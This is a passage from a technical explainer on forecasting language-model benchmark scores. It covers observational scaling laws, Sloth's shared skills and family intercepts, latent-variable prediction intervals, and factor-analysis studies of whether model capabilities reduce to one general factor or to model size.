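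In another check, they varied the share of models held out from 60% down to 5%, and set the limit either by compute or by accuracy on the task. Predictions from the three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute in seven of the eight combinations of task and limit. The two errors were almost equal on word unscrambling with an accuracy limit. The exception was Persian questions with a compute limit, where the components' overall error was about twice that of compute.

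The appendices contain a few other weak results. The forecast for transcribing words into phonetic symbols missed the actual trend, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks tests anything similar. On BIG-Bench Hard, training compute alone also gave reasonable forecasts. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many tasks removes much of the noise.

### Forecasting agents from ordinary benchmarks

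Agent benchmarks give a model tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as finding something on a website, and they cost much more to run than multiple-choice tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to two of them, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using models trained to follow instructions. They held out the best tenth of the models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard.

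The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. HumanEval, the coding benchmark, got the largest weight on both, which seems reasonable because many agent tasks involve writing commands or code.

This result, probably the paper's most striking, rests on thin evidence. If GPT-4 alone made up the top tenth on AgentBoard, there were fewer than 20 models in total, which is few for fitting a curve with five adjustable numbers. Using one component instead of three raised the AgentBoard error to 14 points, and using four raised it to 13. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead of a tenth, the forecasts were too low.

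They also had to take most of the commercial models' standard scores from the developers' own reports. Developers don't all test the same way, so some of these scores may not be comparable with those of the open models.

### The registered predictions

Researchers can easily tune a method until it fits the models they already have. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models at the time.

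The formulas remained fairly accurate, as the last column of the table shows. They worsened most clearly on GSM8K with direct answers, where the error rose from 3 to 5 points. If the 5-point error covers all 50 models, the error on the new ones alone was about 7 points. Ruan and colleagues describe this forecast as a bit off.

Ruan and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks from a newer public leaderboard: GPQA, the hardest problems in MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard. The errors were between 3 and 5 points, compared with 5 to 16 points for forecasts from compute. They fitted new curves for these benchmarks and left out others on which the open models did little better than chance, so these were not registered predictions.

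The formula registered in advance predicts one score from a model's other scores. It could be applied to Llama 3.1 405B only after Meta had trained the model and its results on the standard benchmarks had been measured, so registering the formula in advance did not make it a forecast of an unbuilt model.

### What it would take to reach an unbuilt model

All the main tests have the same limit. They predict one score of an existing model from its other scores. A developer with a finished model can use this to estimate its score on an expensive agent benchmark from cheap benchmarks, or to judge whether a prompting technique will keep working on stronger models. But a planned model has no scores to predict from. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues clarified that their predictions come from benchmark scores, not training compute, and they list this as a limitation.

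Only the second equation, the compute link, can reach a model that nobody has trained. Substituting it into the third gives

Y = σ(w · (α_f + β_f log C) + c)

For word unscrambling and the Llama 2 family, the published coefficients give a predicted score of σ(2.00 log(C/10²¹) − 6.11), where C is training compute in FLOP. That is 47% for a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 87% for one trained with 10²⁵. These scores are forecast from compute, but they depend on a line fitted to three models.

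The main tests did not cover this step. A small experiment in an appendix comes closest, predicting the performance of larger models from compute within a single family. It used Qwen1.5 for the non-arithmetic tasks and OPT for the arithmetic ones. For each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on the other. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on the set-up and that such forecasts usually need at least five models. Few families have that many. Other researchers have tested forecasts for a family's larger models more thoroughly.

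The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because the first component is a weighted sum of scores that can't exceed 100%. Ability in an item response model has no such maximum. For Llama 2, the first component alone adds about 23 points to MMLU for each tenfold increase in compute (0.52 × 0.45). The largest Llama 2 model scores 70%, so the predicted score is 93% with ten times the compute and 117% with a hundred times. Benchmarks hard enough for the planned model would delay this problem, but existing small models would score near the floor on them.

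Ruan and colleagues also assume that models have not seen the benchmark questions during training and that models in the same family are equally efficient, and they mention that either assumption could fail. If a model has seen the questions, its scores overstate its abilities, and the forecast for the target task will be too high. Efficiency may differ within a family if, for example, the developer improved the data between one size and the next. Such differences matter mainly for the link between compute and ability, while contamination affects every forecast that uses the scores.

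### Choosing a small set of models

Evaluating 47 models on a new task is a lot of work, even if somebody else paid for the training. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set that would give nearly the same curve. They used a standard criterion from experimental design called V-optimality, which picks the set of models with the lowest expected prediction error, averaged over all the models:

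minimise Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

S is the table of abilities for all the models, S_M is the same table for the chosen ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With one ability per model, the expression is the sum of squared abilities for all the models divided by the same sum for the chosen ones. Suppose five models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10, and there is money to test two. Testing the models at −2 and 2 gives 10/8 = 1.25, and testing those at −1 and 1 gives 10/2 = 5. The first choice has a quarter of the expected squared error because widely spaced points determine a line more precisely.

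The criterion uses only the abilities, so a researcher can choose the models before running the new task. The 21 families were few enough for Ruan and colleagues to try every combination of whole families. Twelve models chosen by the criterion gave GSM8K forecasts about as accurate as those from all 47. Randomly chosen sets gave much worse forecasts, even with 20 models, although the plotted examples come from a single random draw.

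One of the recommended sets has 12 models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon families. It is now badly out of date, but anyone can rerun the search on newer models. The selection criterion is weaker for hard tasks because it assumes a straight-line fit, in which every result is equally informative, whereas near-zero scores contribute little to fitting an S-curve. For a task that most models fail, it would be better to include more models that sometimes succeed.

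### Later work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the idea, often with changes that address one of these problems. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the separate steps with a statistical model of benchmark performance that is meant to extend to language models outside the sample.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also uses a mixed collection of models, but it estimates the upper edge of their performance after post-training (the training that follows text prediction) instead of a typical score. This estimate may suit a developer who wants to know what is achievable. The paper also cites evidence that training models on the test task makes their scores look more predictable, so a close fit across published models may partly reflect how many developers prepared for the same benchmarks.

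*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses weak models' near-zero scores on hard tasks by varying how much help a model gets with each problem and fitting ability and hint level together. Its results suggest that this predicts benchmark accuracy better than ability alone, both across a family and when ranking models from different families. Hints presumably help because a model that always fails a problem unaided may solve it with a large hint, and the size of the hint it needs provides information that a score of zero does not. The savings could be large for agent evaluations, since the paper puts one run of a cyberattack simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per model.

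*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) extends the idea to robotics-style tasks, examining whether public benchmark scores can predict how much an AI system will improve over repeated attempts at physical tasks. It compares seven systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4, using their average score on 17 public benchmarks, and finds that the public scores separate the systems differently than the physical tasks do. Seven systems are too few to fit three abilities confidently, and the public benchmarks may not cover the skills that the physical tasks require.

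## How can a forecast carry over from one model family to another?

A developer with a new training recipe often has only one or two small models that use it, or none, but can look up the scores of hundreds of models from other families. How much those scores help depends on which coefficients of the compute link, θ = α + β log C, the families share.

| Compute link | Coefficients for F families | Models needed from a new family |
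|---|---|---|
| One line for all: α + β log C | 2 | None |
| Own intercept, shared slope: α_f + β log C | F + 1 | One |
| Own intercept and slope: α_f + β_f log C | 2F | Two |

Suppose family A has two models, trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, whose abilities are −1 and 0. Family B has a better training recipe, and its models, trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, have abilities of 2 and 3. In each family, ten times the compute adds 1 to ability. But a single line fitted to all four models has a slope of 1.4 per tenfold increase in compute, because the family with the better recipe also used more compute.

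Now a developer trains the first model of a third family with 10²² FLOP, measures its ability as 0.5, and wants a forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP. The single line predicts an ability of 3.1. Starting from the new model's ability and applying the slope of 1 found within families A and B gives 2.5. On the five-item benchmark from the worked example, these abilities give scores of 77% and 70%. If the new family gains only 0.8 in ability per tenfold increase in compute, its score will be 65%, so the single line's forecast will be 12 percentage points too high and the shared slope's will be 5 points too high.

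With two models from a new family, a developer can fit a slope for that family alone, but the slope may be unreliable. Suppose abilities scatter around the family's line with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two models were trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Extending the line through them to 10²³ FLOP gives a standard error of 0.22. With a shared slope, the standard error from scatter is only 0.07, but the forecast is also off by 1.5 times the difference between the shared slope and the family's true slope. The separate slope is better only if that difference exceeds about 0.14, or 0.42 if the scatter is 0.3.

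### One curve for every family

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested the simplest choice on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens. Scaled compute adjusts for differences in this balance between families, but not for differences in data quality.

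Owen then fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually with larger increases. Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors.

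The study also extrapolated the BIG-Bench curve to the human level of 80%. It estimated that models would reach that level at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second figure is about eight times the first, so the forecast was quite uncertain even for an average over many tasks.

Epoch AI also found that steep rises were hard to predict far ahead from low-scoring models alone. Suppose one model scores 26% on a four-option benchmark and a second, with ten times the compute, scores 28%. A logistic curve with a floor of 25% predicts 46% for a model with a hundred times the compute of the second. If the first model had scored 25.5% instead, the forecast would be 71%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than that half point.

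Scores from stronger models in other families can show how steeply performance on the benchmark rises. The scores of the new family's weak models are then needed only to estimate where that family sits on the curve.

### Sloth: shared skills and separate intercepts

Maia Polo and colleagues designed Sloth, whose pass@k experiment came up earlier, as a compromise between one line for all families and a separate line for each. They use whole benchmarks as the units and assume that a few abilities, which they call skills, determine a model's scores on all of them. For benchmark j and skill k:

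score_j = g_j + (1 − g_j) σ_j(λ_j · θ + c_j)

θ_k = α_fk + β_k1 log N + β_k2 log D + β_k3 log N log D

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and f the family. Each benchmark has its own loadings λ_j and constant c_j, and each skill has its own three β coefficients, all of which are the same for every family. Only the intercepts α_fk differ between families, so they have to account for all other differences in the training recipe, including data quality and any training after text prediction.

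If size and tokens have equal coefficients and their product has a coefficient of zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary compute link with a shared slope. The product lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much text it is trained on. Maia Polo and colleagues added it after comparing families on two benchmarks. Scores barely rose with size in Pythia, a family trained on relatively little text, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more. The researchers took the equation's form from economics, where it describes how efficiently firms turn inputs into output.

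Sloth has two main versions. The basic one uses the logistic curve for σ_j and usually fixes the guessing floor at chance. The full one uses a small neural network to learn a separate curve for each benchmark, and each curve can only rise. The fitting program adjusts all the coefficients together by gradient descent, which takes seconds on a laptop. Like joint estimation, this method can miss the best solution, so several starting points are worth trying.

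Sharing skills across benchmarks reduces the number of coefficients. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 53 families, counting base and instruction-tuned models separately, Maia Polo and colleagues' formula has 228 coefficients, while a compute law with a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark has 672. A new family adds three unknown numbers instead of 12, and its one small model provides up to 12 scores for estimating them.

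### How well Sloth predicts larger models

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on data from 30 model families, again counting instruction-tuned versions in the same family as their base models. The scores came from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with six benchmarks in each. The older set included MMLU and GSM8K, and the newer set included competition mathematics and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a given number of times.

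For each test family, Maia Polo and colleagues included only the smallest model in the training data and predicted the scores of the larger ones. If the test family consisted of base models, they also removed its instruction-tuned relatives from the training data, and vice versa. They tested 19 families on the older benchmarks, 12 on the newer ones and 11 on all twelve benchmarks together.

The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, that Maia Polo and colleagues report. Every method in the table that relies on skills or principal components uses three.

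| Method | Older six | Newer six | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, one curve for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Compute, own intercepts | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Size and tokens, own intercepts, no shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Principal components predicted from compute | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Basic Sloth | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Full Sloth | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Full Sloth, one intercept for all families | 7.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

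Most of the improvement comes from giving each family its own intercept. Adding these intercepts to the compute law reduces error by about 3 points on the older benchmarks, while shared skills reduce it by only 0.2 to 0.6 points compared with an otherwise similar method based on size and tokens. The basic version, which is closest to an ordinary item response model, does no better than the compute law with family intercepts, so the learned curves matter a good deal.

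The best number of skills depends on the benchmarks. On the newer ones, full Sloth's error is 2.9 points with two skills and 3.5 with three, but across all twelve benchmarks, three skills do best. A developer would have to choose the number before seeing the large model's scores, so the best result in each column slightly overstates the accuracy to expect.

The principal-component method adapts observational scaling laws to models nobody has trained. It predicts each component with a straight line in log compute, then converts the components back into scores. Its errors were particularly large on GSM8K, at 12 to 15 points, probably because a straight line cannot fit scores that stay near zero and then rise quickly.

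The errors behind these averages differ widely between families. On all twelve benchmarks, the single compute curve missed the larger Llama 3 model by 14.4 points and full Sloth missed it by 3.7. For Falcon, the single compute curve was more accurate, with an error of 4.8 points compared with 7.6 for full Sloth. On the older benchmarks, full Sloth missed the larger Pythia models by 7.6 points, compared with 2.6 for the single compute curve and 1.5 for Sloth with a shared intercept, so Pythia's intercepts must have been badly wrong. Its smallest model has just 70 million parameters, and scores that close to the floor are probably a poor guide to the rest of the family.

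Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the test with the two smallest models of each family, enough to fit separate slopes. The results were similar, so separate slopes apparently had no clear benefit with one extra small model.

They also predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models' results on the coding benchmark HumanEval without using any scores from those models. They used the same method as in the pass@k experiment, but fitted one logistic regression for the whole benchmark. The forecasts were reasonably accurate. A similar test on AgentBench used one intercept for all families, because there was too little data to fit separate ones without overfitting.

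These are real forecasts from size and tokens, unlike the main tests of observational scaling laws. They are still easier than forecasting the largest model anyone has built, because for most test families the data included bigger models from other families. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the learned curves may not extrapolate to models very different from those in the data. They also say that Sloth usually needs at least one model from the target family.

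### What the skills mean

Three skills gave the best forecasts on all twelve benchmarks together, so Maia Polo and colleagues chose that number for interpreting the basic version. They named the skills after looking at the loadings, some of which are shown here:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.43 | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 3.42 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
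| GPQA | 2.30 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| MMLU | 1.71 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| WinoGrande | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| ARC | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| IFEval | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The name "instruction following" fits well, since instruction tuning raised this skill in every family plotted. The name "knowledge" is more doubtful, because ARC and WinoGrande both load more heavily on reasoning than on knowledge, and MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, hardly loads on the knowledge skill at all.

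The loadings also depend on how the skills are defined, which has no effect on the forecasts. Suppose mathematics scores depend on one skill and reading scores on another. A model that instead uses the sum and the difference of the two skills, with the loadings adjusted to match, predicts exactly the same scores. Statisticians call such a change a rotation when it keeps the skills uncorrelated and equally spread out, and they also use the word loosely for changes that let skills correlate.

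Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, for the basic version with fixed floors, the scores determine the benchmark constants but determine the skills only up to changes of this kind. They choose the version that makes the table of loadings easy to read, with many entries close to zero, and they allow the skills to correlate. This choice doesn't matter for forecasting scores, but anyone who claims that a particular skill grows with model size needs to say how the skill was defined.

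### Treating families as random draws

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) keeps Sloth's formula for skills but treats each family's intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, instead of fitting them as separate unknowns. The model also estimates how strongly the intercepts for different skills correlate. All five of Sloth's authors also worked on this paper.

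This matters most for families with little data. Suppose families' intercepts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of a family's only model give an intercept of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, the best estimate is 1.6, because the scores are fairly informative. If the model scores near the floor and the standard error is 2, the best estimate is only 0.4. An uninformative model therefore has little effect on the family's estimate, and the Pythia forecasts needed this protection.

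Scores follow a beta distribution around the value the logistic curve predicts, as in Beta-IRT, with a separate precision for each benchmark. Cai, Cui and colleagues fix the guessing floors in advance and fit the model by marginal estimation, averaging the likelihood over each family's possible intercepts.

If the model is correct and the families are independent, the estimates provably approach the true values as the number of families grows, even when each family has only a few models and the number of benchmarks stays the same. The errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of families. Sloth has no such guarantee, because each new family adds new intercepts to estimate.

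The 285 models from 170 families in the data are probably not independent, because fine-tuned versions count as separate families even though many start from the same base models. Families also average fewer than two models each, and a family with only one model can't show how skills change with size. The standard errors are therefore likely to be too small.

Cai, Cui and colleagues settle the choice of rotation with anchor benchmarks, each of which may load on only one skill. They fit four skills, anchored by MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. A rotation that mixed the mathematics skill with another would break the one-skill rule, because MATH would then load on two skills. The other eight benchmarks can load on all four skills.

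The anchors give each skill a stable meaning, but that meaning comes from the researchers' judgement. In the Sloth fit above, HellaSwag loaded about equally on two skills. Making it an anchor defines whatever it measures as a single skill.

These are the fitted slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

| | MATH | IFEval | HellaSwag | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log parameters | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.11) |
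| Log tokens | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.08) | 0.45 (0.15) |
| Product | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.03) | −0.04 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.05) |

Logarithms are natural, and one unit of skill is one standard deviation of the differences between families. Near a billion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the product term vanishes, a tenfold increase in compute split evenly between model size and training text adds about 1.4 units to the mathematics skill. A difference of one standard deviation between families therefore matches the effect of about five times the compute in mathematics. For instruction following, it matches the effect of nearly fifty times the compute, which makes sense because much of that skill comes from later training.

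The two studies disagree about which skills need more training text and which need a larger model. Maia Polo and colleagues calculated the best split of about 10²⁴ FLOP between parameters and training tokens for each skill. They got 12 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge, the skill on which HellaSwag loads, and 72 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens for reasoning, which includes mathematics. With nearly the same budget, Cai, Cui and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 180 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens for HellaSwag and 11 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for MATH.

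Part of the disagreement may come from the different definitions of the skills. The data also make it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. If all the models in a family were trained on the same amount of text, the direct effect of tokens can't be distinguished from a higher family intercept, so the estimate depends on the families in which the amount varied. All four solutions also lie at the edge of the permitted range. Forecasts may still be good for a model with an ordinary balance of size and text, but neither formula is reliable for a model with an unusual balance.

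### Prediction intervals

Sloth gives a single predicted score for each benchmark, while Cai, Cui and colleagues also calculate a range. Their program draws plausible values for the slopes, loadings and other shared coefficients, then for the family's intercepts given the scores of its smaller models. It uses these values to calculate the expected score and draws a simulated score from the beta distribution. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the simulated scores form the prediction interval.

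The intervals were tested on larger models from known families, including Qwen2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, with related models of the same size removed from the data. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, were much wider. Scores on those two benchmarks do not rise steadily with model size.

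This is encouraging, though intervals that are too wide would also contain nearly all the scores. The test covered only about ten models, and the errors on one model's benchmarks are related because they share family intercepts. A model that is better than expected at mathematics will probably beat its forecast on both MATH and GSM8K. Checking whether 95% intervals cover 95% of scores would take many more families.

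Most of the intervals' width came from variation in scores that the formula doesn't explain, not from uncertainty in the coefficients, so adding more families of the same kind would narrow them only a little. Cai, Cui and colleagues suggest adding information about the data mixture or later training, which might help more.

The intervals also assume that all families have the same slopes. Cai, Cui and colleagues list separate slopes as future work, noting that base and instruction-tuned models may gain differently from extra parameters or text. If slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.2 per tenfold increase in compute, a forecast for 100 times more compute has an extra standard error of 0.4 in ability. The intervals omit this error, so they are likely too narrow for long extrapolations.

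### A family with no trained model

If a family has no trained model, the forecaster has no scores for estimating its intercept and has to draw it from the distribution across all families. The forecast interval must therefore include the variation between families.

We can return to the five-item benchmark and suppose that a typical family would have an ability of 2 at the planned compute. Families' intercepts have a standard deviation of 1, and individual models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of 0.3. All other coefficients are known, and any small models already trained lie exactly on the typical family's line.

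| Models already trained in the family | 95% interval for ability | Corresponding scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 to 4.0 | 32% to 87% |
| One | 1.2 to 2.8 | 52% to 74% |
| Two | 1.3 to 2.7 | 53% to 73% |

The first small model removes more than half of the uncertainty, and the second removes very little. In practice, a second model is more useful than that small reduction suggests, because it gives some warning if the family's slope is unusual.

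Even the wide interval for a family with no trained model assumes that the family resembles those in the data. Developers usually design new training recipes to improve on old ones, so a forecast centred on the average past family will tend to be too low. When Maia Polo and colleagues used one set of intercepts for every family in the basic version of Sloth, the error for Llama 3 on the newer benchmarks was about 21 points.

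Without testing any model from the new family, a developer can also look at what the best models have achieved with the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits its upper edge of performance to older models and checks it against later releases. The edge stayed mostly stable across generations, except in mathematical reasoning, where it kept rising. A new family could therefore beat every earlier model trained with the same compute in mathematics, and an interval based only on past families would probably not contain its score.

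## How many abilities are there, and is the main one just model size?

The forecasts described so far used one to four abilities. One is enough if benchmark scores rise and fall together across models, so that a model's results on one set of questions predict its results on the rest.

Researchers usually test this with factor analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

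score on benchmark k = λ_k · θ + e_k

The principal components in observational scaling laws have no such error term, so the quirks of a single benchmark can affect the ability estimates. Psychologists call a factor that raises scores on every test a general factor. Charles Spearman described one in people in 1904.

### One general factor or several

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in 591 models from a public leaderboard, narrowed down from 3,862, many of which were near copies of one another. The average correlation between any two of the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests.

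The researchers expected four smaller factors under the general one, taken from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. That model failed because it gave two of the factors negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably, once three pairs of similar tests were allowed to share variance that the factors didn't explain. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

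This choice of tests made a strong general factor likely. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so together they provided little more information than one would have.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. These factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The average correlation between tasks was lower in this study, at 0.56.

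The language modeling factor depends mainly on four tasks that directly test a model's grasp of ordinary text, mostly by measuring how well it predicts the next token. Ilić and Gignac used no such tasks, so they could not have found this factor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be stronger at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but weaker at language modeling (−0.50). This contrast is good evidence against a single ability, but a sample of only base models would not show it.

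The three-factor model fits poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. It scores 0.70 on a standard index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The exact loadings are also unreliable because the data include barely more models than tasks.

The count also depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Parallel analysis, a strict and popular rule, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in random data of the same size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions a study that used looser rules and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

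### Putting model size into the abilities

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a sample with a wide range of sizes will show a general factor even if benchmark scores are correlated only because they all depend on size. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Their smaller factor rose with size only up to about 15 to 20 billion parameters and then levelled off.

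Kearns suspected that such general factors are mostly stand-ins for size, and tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 of the subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The test used what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, which can be written as

log[(S − g)/(1 − S)] = λ · θ + e

θ = w log N + ε

S is a model's score on a subtask, g is the guessing floor, and N is the number of parameters. The left side of the first equation is the log-odds of success after removing the effect of guessing, so the abilities affect scores through the usual S-shaped curve. The second equation is the earlier latent regression with several abilities and with model size in place of compute. Kearns used five abilities, based on parallel analysis.

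To see what each change contributed, Kearns also fitted versions with a straight line in place of the curve, and versions without size:

| Curve | Size included | Shares of the two largest factors | Error of fit (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| Logistic | No | 41% and 37% | 0.062 |
| Logistic | Yes | 41% and 36% | 0.068 |

Each share is a fraction of the variance that the subtasks have in common. The dominant factor had already split in the second row, where the model does not include size, so the logistic curve must be responsible. Kearns mistakenly concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. Zhu at first also attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to correcting for size, but later withdrew that reading.

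Adding model size improved the AIC, which shows that size helps predict benchmark scores. But the general factor may still reflect more than size.

Other results from the same data suggest that the main ability is more than model size. Size explained 47% of the variance in the 72% factor, so more than half was due to something else. Kearns also removed the part of each subtask score that size predicts. The average correlation between subtasks then dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, but it should have dropped to about zero if size were the only thing they shared.

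The two large factors in the logistic version may still have a common cause. Kearns's model allows factors to correlate, and both large factors rise with model size. A different rotation could describe the same scores with one general factor and some smaller ones.

Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, because it ignores how much text a model was trained on. Within a single model family, Ruan and colleagues' first component followed log compute closely. A factor that follows scale is a problem for Kearns, who wants to know what benchmarks measure, but it is the most useful kind for forecasting a larger model's scores from its compute.

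### Predicting a held-out subtask

Kearns then tested how well the abilities predict new scores. For each subtask, Kearns estimated five abilities from the other 18 subtasks. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to learn how its scores depend on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The table gives the average squared errors in log-odds. The last column leaves out Temporal Sequences, the subtask with the largest errors.

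| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Both sets of abilities clearly beat size alone. The difference between the two sets is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from Temporal Sequences. Kearns's test seems to have treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

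The comparison with size is also uneven, because the abilities come from the stronger models' own scores on 18 similar subtasks, which a developer would not have for an unbuilt model. Since both sets had five dimensions, the test doesn't show whether one ability would have predicted the held-out scores just as well.

### Frontier models and release dates

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their strongest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Zhu took the data from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work or tasks with tools, such as handling a bank customer's request.

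Parallel analysis kept one factor. The second factor explained less variance than a single benchmark does, and fell well below the threshold from random data. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

Zhu then removed the trend over time from each benchmark, and the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over the period, including compute, data and training methods, so this result can't separate the effect of model size from the rest.

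In a second test, Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11, to see whether three factors predict better than one number. The average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it was about as large for the eight other benchmarks. There was therefore no sign that the economic benchmarks require a separate ability.

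Three factors predicted better than the average only with linear methods. They did worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall. Even the linear gain could arise without distinct abilities, because three inputs let the program weight the 11 benchmarks differently for each target, while the average weights them equally.

### Structure that comes from the answer format

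Some of the variation that a single ability misses has little to do with skill. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the right-or-wrong answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Their method adds a term to the one-parameter item response model:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ_i − b_j − d_ij

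Every model and every question has a position on a two-dimensional map, and d_ij is the distance between model i and question j. A model does better on questions close to it than expected from its overall ability. The program estimates the positions from the answers, without any information about the questions' topics.

On several subtasks, the map separated questions by their correct answer. In Web of Lies, which asks whether a person in a logic puzzle is telling the truth, it put the "yes" questions in one group and the "no" questions in another. One model got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, and another did the reverse. The first probably answered "yes" every time and the second "no", so a factor that separates them measures a preference for one of those words.

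Such preferences can also make subtasks correlate. In Navigate, 145 of the 250 answers are "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores 58% and one that always answers "yes" scores 42%. Any other subtask with an uneven split will also separate these two models, even though they are equally skilled. This may account for some of the shared variance in Kearns's data, which come from the same leaderboard.

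Luo and colleagues then gave each model a separate adjustment for each correct answer. Leaving these adjustments out of the scores sometimes changed the rankings greatly. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers ranked 344th and 396th with the adjustments, but 97th and 814th without them. It would be wrong to treat the second ranking as the true one, because in a separate experiment with 17 models, removing similar adjustments moved the ranking further from the one obtained by scoring the full text of each answer.

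In a sample of 100 models, the map improved predictions of answers held out from the fit, even after allowing for the subtask and the correct answer. But those models' positions on the map came from their answers to thousands of other questions. A planned model has no position yet, and Luo and colleagues don't try to predict one from size or compute.

### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of two abilities growing at different rates. It tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Most of the models answered in three ways: directly, after writing out their reasoning, and as an agent that could keep notes in files.

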